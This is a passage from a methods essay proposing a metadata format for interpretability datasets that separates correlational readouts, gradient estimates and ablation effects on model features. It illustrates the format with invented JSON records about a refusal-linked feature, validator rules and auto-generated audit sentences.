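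CausalBench also shows how merged evidence can distort later evaluations. It scores predicted links against held-out cells and existing databases, including STRING. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge that some of STRING's links are less reliable because they come from co-expression or text mining. In the competition, a method called CATRAN did comparatively well against the databases but gained little from additional interventions. Chevalley and colleagues suspect that CATRAN had mainly learned which genes are active together, and that it scored well because the databases contain many such pairs. An interpretability benchmark that scored causal methods against automatic feature labels would have the same flaw, since most of those labels describe the text that activates a feature.

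## A record format that keeps the two kinds apart

The evidence labels in biology and medicine worked best when they recorded what researchers had done and stayed attached to each number. A dataset about a model's internals could do the same, with one record per number and a fixed set of fields in each record. The format below combines the findings so far. Most of its parts already exist somewhere, but nobody seems to have built or tested the whole format.

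### Precedents from test scores and datasets

People also copy AI test scores without their context. Published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, include both 63.7 and 48.8. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Every Eval Ever* that the two results came from different testing software. Their project stores results from many sources in one format. Each record can include who ran the test, on which model, with which settings, and how to read the metric. By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results.

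*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines this collection with descriptions of the tests and models on a public website. The site breaks every score down into a path. For example, the path for the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" specifies a particular source, a version of the test called MATH-500, its advanced problems, and accuracy as the metric. If a setting is missing, the site shows the gap but doesn't grade it.

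The main precedent for datasets is Croissant, a standard file that describes a dataset's contents to software. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) designed it to work without changes to the data itself, so it is easy to add to old datasets. MLCommons (2026), the organisation behind the standard, reports that 700,000 datasets now have a Croissant file.

As of version 1.1, a Croissant file can link a single column or value to a term in an outside vocabulary. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) gives the example of a mean age of 42.51 linked to "arithmetic mean" in a statistics vocabulary. A feature dataset could link a column to "intervention effect" in the same way if somebody published a vocabulary of evidence kinds. But the specification leaves users to interpret outside terms, so a program that doesn't know the vocabulary would load the numbers and ignore the link.

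### The required fields

The table lists eleven fields, a reason for each from the earlier findings, and the nearest existing use.

| Field | Content | Reason | Nearest existing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | The feature, neuron or attention head, and its SAE if it has one | A feature number means nothing without its SAE | Neuronpedia |
| Model and layer | Exact version and position | Two truth directions differed greatly in one model and hardly at all in a larger one | Neuronpedia |
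| Measured in | Original model, replacement model or probe | A link can have a weight of zero although removing its source changes the original model | None of the tools compared earlier |
| Procedure | What the researcher did | "Ablation" covers several different edits | Gene Ontology codes |
| Evidence kind | One of the four kinds | Gradients predict the sign of an ablation's effect far better than probes do | Reference feature atlases, as a design |
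| Estimand | The exact quantity, in one phrase | Readers often find a causal meaning in "associated" | Checklist by Joshi and colleagues |
| Prompts | The texts, and how the researcher chose them | An average can hide opposite effects | MIB |
| Edit and its size | Old value, new value, token positions | Gradient estimates fail for very strong steering | Commands in the circuit-tracer library |
| Output metric | What the researcher scored, and how | A patch removed 46.7% of a score gap but changed 4.2% of answers | Batzner and colleagues |
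| Control | A comparison edit and its result | Patching the whole MLP had the opposite effect to patching one direction in it | Individual papers |
| Uncertainty | An interval, and the number of prompts | Some benchmark differences are smaller than the noise | Batzner and colleagues |

Batzner and colleagues include a field in their format only if some framework or publication already reports it, most contributors consider it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others can probably supply it in future. The eleven fields in this format all meet the first condition if individual papers count. We don't know whether most researchers would consider them all necessary, because nobody has asked them.

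The prompts field should record how the prompts were grouped as well as the name of the prompt set. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the prompts for a task instead of grouping them by answer and length, most of a typical probe slope came from differences in the correct answer and prompt length. The field should also separate the prompts used to choose a feature from those used to measure its effect. If the same prompts are used for both, a feature picked for its large effect will usually look more influential than it is.

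The metric needs the same care because one name can refer to several quantities. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. Batzner and colleagues calculated it for Llama-2-7B on the same text and got 5.47 when they divided the total prediction error by the number of tokens, but 8.79 when they divided it by the number of words. In interpretability, Lan and colleagues warn that switching between a model's raw scores and its probabilities can change which components rank as important.

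Two optional fields would help people who want to use readouts as forecasts. Guo and colleagues suggest reporting both the gradient estimate for each planned intervention, with an interval from new prompts, and the share of the edit that lies outside the span of the recorded activations. If that share is large, the recordings alone could not have determined the effect.

### Deriving the causal level from the procedure

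An uploader should enter the procedure, and a program should then look up the evidence kind and causal level in a public table:

| Procedure | Evidence kind | Causal level |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, probe accuracy, activation frequency | Readout | Association |
| Ablation, patching or steering, scored on the model's output | Intervention effect | Intervention |
| Slope multiplied by a planned edit | Gradient estimate | Disputed |
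| Feature direction multiplied by the final matrix | Weight-derived quantity | None |
| Ablation scored only on a linear probe | Readout | Association |

The last row covers metrics such as SAEBench's TPP, in which the language model never runs with the edit.

People agree more readily on what a researcher did than on how strong a claim it supports, and they sometimes revise the level they assign to a procedure, as Joshi and colleagues did with interchange interventions. If a dataset stores the procedure, its maintainers can handle such a change by editing one row of the lookup table and giving the table a new version number. They would have to re-examine every affected record if the dataset stored only the level.

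Each record should also link to the code or to a description of the steps, because a short name for the procedure can be wrong. When Joshi and colleagues checked a sample of their classifications against the original papers, two of the errors were methods with an interventional component that the first reading had missed. Many papers combine probes with ablations, so each number needs its own record. Joshi and colleagues similarly matched every claim to the method that directly supported it.

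### Storing labels with their examples

A feature's text label depends on which passages the labeler saw. Suppose all the honest answers in a set of examples are also formal, and all the dishonest ones are casual. Then "honesty" and "formality" are equally good labels for a feature that separates the two groups. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a label applies to the feature and the set of examples together, and that researchers should record the label, the feature and the examples.

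Neuronpedia's upload formats put labels and example texts in separate files. A graph file must contain a label for every node, and a feature-details file must contain example texts, but neither has a field for the other kind of data. The graph file can link to the feature details, but the link is optional, so someone who downloads only the graph may have no way to check its labels.

In the proposed format, each label is a separate record that contains the label's text, its author (a person or a named language model), and the exact passages or output tokens the author used. A reader who sees the label "cities" could then check whether it came from texts about cities or from output tokens that name them. To test the label against different examples, a researcher would add a second label record and keep the first.

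### One feature as two records

The following records describe an invented feature that is more active on requests the model refuses. The first contains a correlation.

```json
{
  "id": "r1",
  "unit": "sae-x/1234",
  "model": "demo-7b-v1",
  "layer": 20,
  "measured_in": "original",
  "procedure": "pearson_correlation",
  "evidence_kind": "readout",
  "estimand": "correlation of peak activation with refusal",
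  "prompts": "requests-500",
  "edit": null,
  "metric": "refusal (0 or 1)",
  "value": 0.62,
  "control": null,
  "interval_95": [0.56, 0.67]
}
```

The second contains the effect of an ablation on the same prompts.

```json
{
  "id": "r2",
  "unit": "sae-x/1234",
  "model": "demo-7b-v1",
  "layer": 20,
  "measured_in": "original",
  "procedure": "zero_ablation",
  "evidence_kind": "intervention_effect",
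  "estimand": "change in refusal rate after setting the feature to 0",
  "prompts": "requests-500",
  "edit": {"set_to": 0, "tokens": "all", "mean_size": 3.1},
  "metric": "refusal rate",
  "value": -0.01,
  "control": {"edit": "random active feature, same size", "value": -0.008},
  "interval_95": [-0.03, 0.01]
}
```

The feature is a good indicator of refusal, but ablating it has no detectable effect, and ablating a random feature gives almost the same result. A companion file with the result for every prompt would show whether the average is small because opposite effects partly cancel, such as ablation stopping 15 refusals and causing 10 new ones. Batzner and colleagues offer such a file as an option for test scores.

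### Rules for a validator

A validator is a program that checks a file before a database accepts it. Neuronpedia and the *Every Eval Ever* project both have one, and the *Every Eval Ever* validator checks for required fields, data types and permitted values. A validator for this format would add rules about evidence.

| Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| An intervention effect has an edit and a control | An effect of 0.2 "after ablation", with no replacement value or comparison |
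| A readout has no edit | A correlation with a steering strength attached |
| The evidence kind matches the lookup table | A probe's accuracy marked as an intervention effect |
| A column contains one estimand | An "importance" column with correlations for some features and ablation effects for others |
| A missing value stays missing | A zero for every feature that nobody ablated |
| A label has its examples | "Deception feature" with no passages |

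The ban on a shared "importance" column is the simplest rule to apply and probably prevents the most confusion. Once observational and interventional numbers are in the same column, anyone can sort or average them together, and nobody can separate them without going back to the source.

Treating missing values as zeros does similar damage. Suppose researchers ablate 500 of an SAE's 16,000 features and find an average effect of 0.10. If an export fills the blanks with zeros, the average drops to about 0.003, and 15,500 untested features appear to have no effect. Neuronpedia's graph format permits an empty value for a node's activation but has no field for the reason it is empty. Batzner and colleagues leave out unknown settings and record that they are absent, so that no default value replaces them. A feature dataset could also record a reason, such as "not run" or "run failed".

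Strict rules could keep useful data out. Reuel and colleagues accept partial records for this reason, as do Batzner and colleagues. The validator could do the same with an ablation that lacks a control, by storing the number as "intervention, incomplete" and leaving it out of searches for intervention effects until the uploader adds the control. But the validator can't check whether a control is any good. A record that compares steering with an enormous vector to steering with a tiny random one would pass.

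### Averaging, ranking and showing side by side

Two features show why observational and interventional evidence need separate columns. The effect in the table is the size of the change in the refusal rate after ablation.

| Feature | Correlation with refusal | Effect of ablation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages are identical, but ablating A does nothing, while ablating B changes the refusal rate by 50 percentage points. The idle feature in the toy model had exactly A's values, so A is not far-fetched. An auditor needs B to change the model's refusals but should use A if the goal is only to detect them.

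A better formula wouldn't solve this. A comes first if the correlation gets more than half the weight, and B does if it gets less, so the weights decide the result. Averaging the features' ranks produces another tie, since each is first on one measure and second on the other. The average of the correlation and the effect also depends on the units. With effects in percentage points, B scores 25.25 and A still scores 0.5.

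Whether people can combine numbers depends on what the numbers have in common:

| Operation | What must match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The whole estimand, including edit, metric and model | Ablation effects of one feature in five samples of the same kind of prompt |
| Rank together | Everything except the unit | Ablation effects of 500 features on the same prompts |
| Show side by side | The unit | A correlation and an ablation effect for one feature |

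If the samples come from different populations of prompts, the average needs to be weighted by how common each population is. A list for choosing what to test next can also include features that nobody has ablated, marked as untested and listed after the measured ones, as in the gene competition.

Some tools will still need a single score for search. That score should be labeled with the weakest kind of evidence used to compute it. Intervention effects are the strongest evidence of whether changing a feature changes the output, followed by gradient estimates. Readouts and weight-derived quantities are tied for last because neither was consistently better in the experiments. A score that averages ablation effects with gradient estimates should therefore be labeled a gradient estimate, and one that includes a correlation should be labeled a readout. This ranking doesn't apply to other questions.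 For example, a recording is direct evidence of how often a feature is active.

Nobody appears to have tried this inheritance rule. It would sometimes understate how informative a score is, as with the combination of probe alignment and recorded activations that identified influential features in Gemma-2-9B. The publisher of such a score can keep its label and check it against ablations of a random sample of features, so that users know how far to trust it.

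The rule applies only to scores that combine evidence for the same thing. It doesn't cover the transport formula, in which an ablation effect and an activation frequency have separate roles. The record of a prediction made with that formula should link to both sources and state the assumption behind the prediction. Croissant already recommends a standard vocabulary for such links, with a "was derived from" relation that can apply to a whole dataset or a single column.

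### Moving old data over

Batzner and colleagues regard reformatting by hand as a large barrier, so they wrote converters for three widely used testing programs. A converter for Neuronpedia's files could assign an evidence kind to most fields automatically:

| Existing field | New record | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| "activation" | Readout | Little, since the file includes the prompt |
| "weight" | Gradient estimate, measured in a replacement model | A check in the original model |
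| "top_logits" | Weight-derived quantity | The tokens' scores, since the format stores only text |
| "clerp" | Label | Its author and examples |

Neuronpedia also accepts graphs from other software, and naming that software is optional. When the name is missing, the converter should record the procedure as "unknown", even if the usual procedure seems likely. The converter also can't recover steering results that users keep private.

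Old records also contain mistakes. Batzner and colleagues never alter a record after accepting it, and they publish corrections and retractions separately. Both LLaMA scores therefore stay in the collection, and readers can see that the software differed. The same rule would suit ablation records. If one laboratory reports an effect of −0.20 and another reports −0.02 for the same feature, the disagreement may come from the replacement value, and overwriting the older record would hide that disagreement.

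### Who fills in the fields?

Voluntary documentation is often incomplete. *CroissantMiner* (2026) cites a finding that people complete the responsible-AI sections of dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, less than 2% of the time. In the *Every Eval Ever* collection, all results include the model's name, but on average across the 31 source formats, only 23% include the temperature setting. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same test, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

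These figures suggest that settings get lost unless somebody saves them when the experiment runs. They don't show that people refuse to fill in forms, because much of the data comes from leaderboards and papers whose authors never saw the form.

Software should therefore fill in as much as possible. According to *CroissantMiner*, the descriptions that platforms generate automatically cover only what a program can infer from the data files, while information about how people collected the data stays in the papers. *Croissant Baker* (2026), another tool for generating these descriptions, includes responsible-AI information only if the user provides it. Interpretability has an advantage because a library must know the layer, the token positions, the feature and the new value to perform an ablation, so it could record all of these automatically. The researcher would still have to write the estimand,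 choose the control and explain the choice of prompts.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires a Croissant file with every dataset submission, according to *CroissantMiner*. With a small addition to such rules, conferences could also require an evidence kind for every numerical column about a model's internals.

### From the record to the audit report

Labels are most likely to disappear when someone copies a number into a report. Copying the data into a spreadsheet loses the Croissant description, and a screenshot loses everything outside the picture. The column name should therefore indicate the kind of evidence, as in "correlation_with_refusal" and "refusal_change_after_ablation". These names are long, but they survive copying and describe the measured quantity. Experience in health research suggests that such descriptions are clearer than "association" or "effect".

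The database could also generate the sentence for the auditor. Reuel and colleagues show the same records in two views. The default view uses plain sentences for policymakers, who told the interviewers they had little time for technical detail, and researchers can open another view with all the settings. When the prompting settings are missing, for instance, the default view shows "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

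The two invented records could produce these sentences:

- "On 500 requests, this feature was more active when the model refused (correlation 0.62, from recordings only; record r1)."
- "Setting this feature to zero changed the refusal rate by −1 percentage point (95% interval −3 to +1), about as much as for a random feature (record r2)."

If r2 did not exist, the database would add a notice that it holds no intervention record for this feature. The auditor who wrote about a "deception feature" would have seen such a notice next to the activation frequency. Auditors could still paraphrase the sentence badly, but a reader could use the record number to find the original.

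The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed mostly liked the website, and one said it saved a lot of time. A systematic study of how people use it is still to come, so there is no direct evidence yet that such sentences change what readers conclude. To test this for interpretability, researchers could give two groups of auditors the same numbers, with evidence labels for only one group, and count the unsupported causal claims in each group's reports.

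### Costs and limits

Most of the eleven fields are the same throughout an experiment, so they don't need to be repeated for each of 16,000 features. A file can state the model, layer, prompts and metric once at the top and then give only the feature, value and interval on each line. Controls take extra compute, but many features can share them if the edits are of similar size. If researchers ablate 500 features and use 20 random ones for comparison, the controls add 4% to the number of runs. Someone who publishes only readouts has no interventions to run or edits to describe.

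Complete records may look more reliable than they are. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. For example, the GPT-2 patch that probably worked through an unused pathway could have had a valid record, and readers could have spotted the problem only from the control. The control's result should therefore appear beside the main value, and websites shouldn't award badges for complete records.

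Some borderline cases will stay disputed, and new methods will add more. The lookup table can mark a level as disputed, as it does for gradient estimates, and a community can settle additions through public proposals and agreement among core contributors, as the *Every Eval Ever* project does. A wrong entry in the table does limited harm because the procedure in each record remains correct. Most of the trouble comes from confusing correlations with ablation effects, and the distinction between those two isn't disputed.

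The format helps least when the variable is vague. Suppose a record lists a 0.2 increase in a model's honesty from steering. The record may label the kind of evidence correctly and give a narrow interval, but the number means little if nobody has decided whether "I'd rather not say" counts as an honest answer. The metric field can name the grader and its instructions, and the companion file can include the graded answers so that readers can check the grading and dispute it. The claim then covers only what that grader counted as honest. Edits have the same problem, because there is no agreed change to a model's activations that counts as "making it less deceptive". Researchers have to define such terms before they can learn much from either a readout or an intervention effect.
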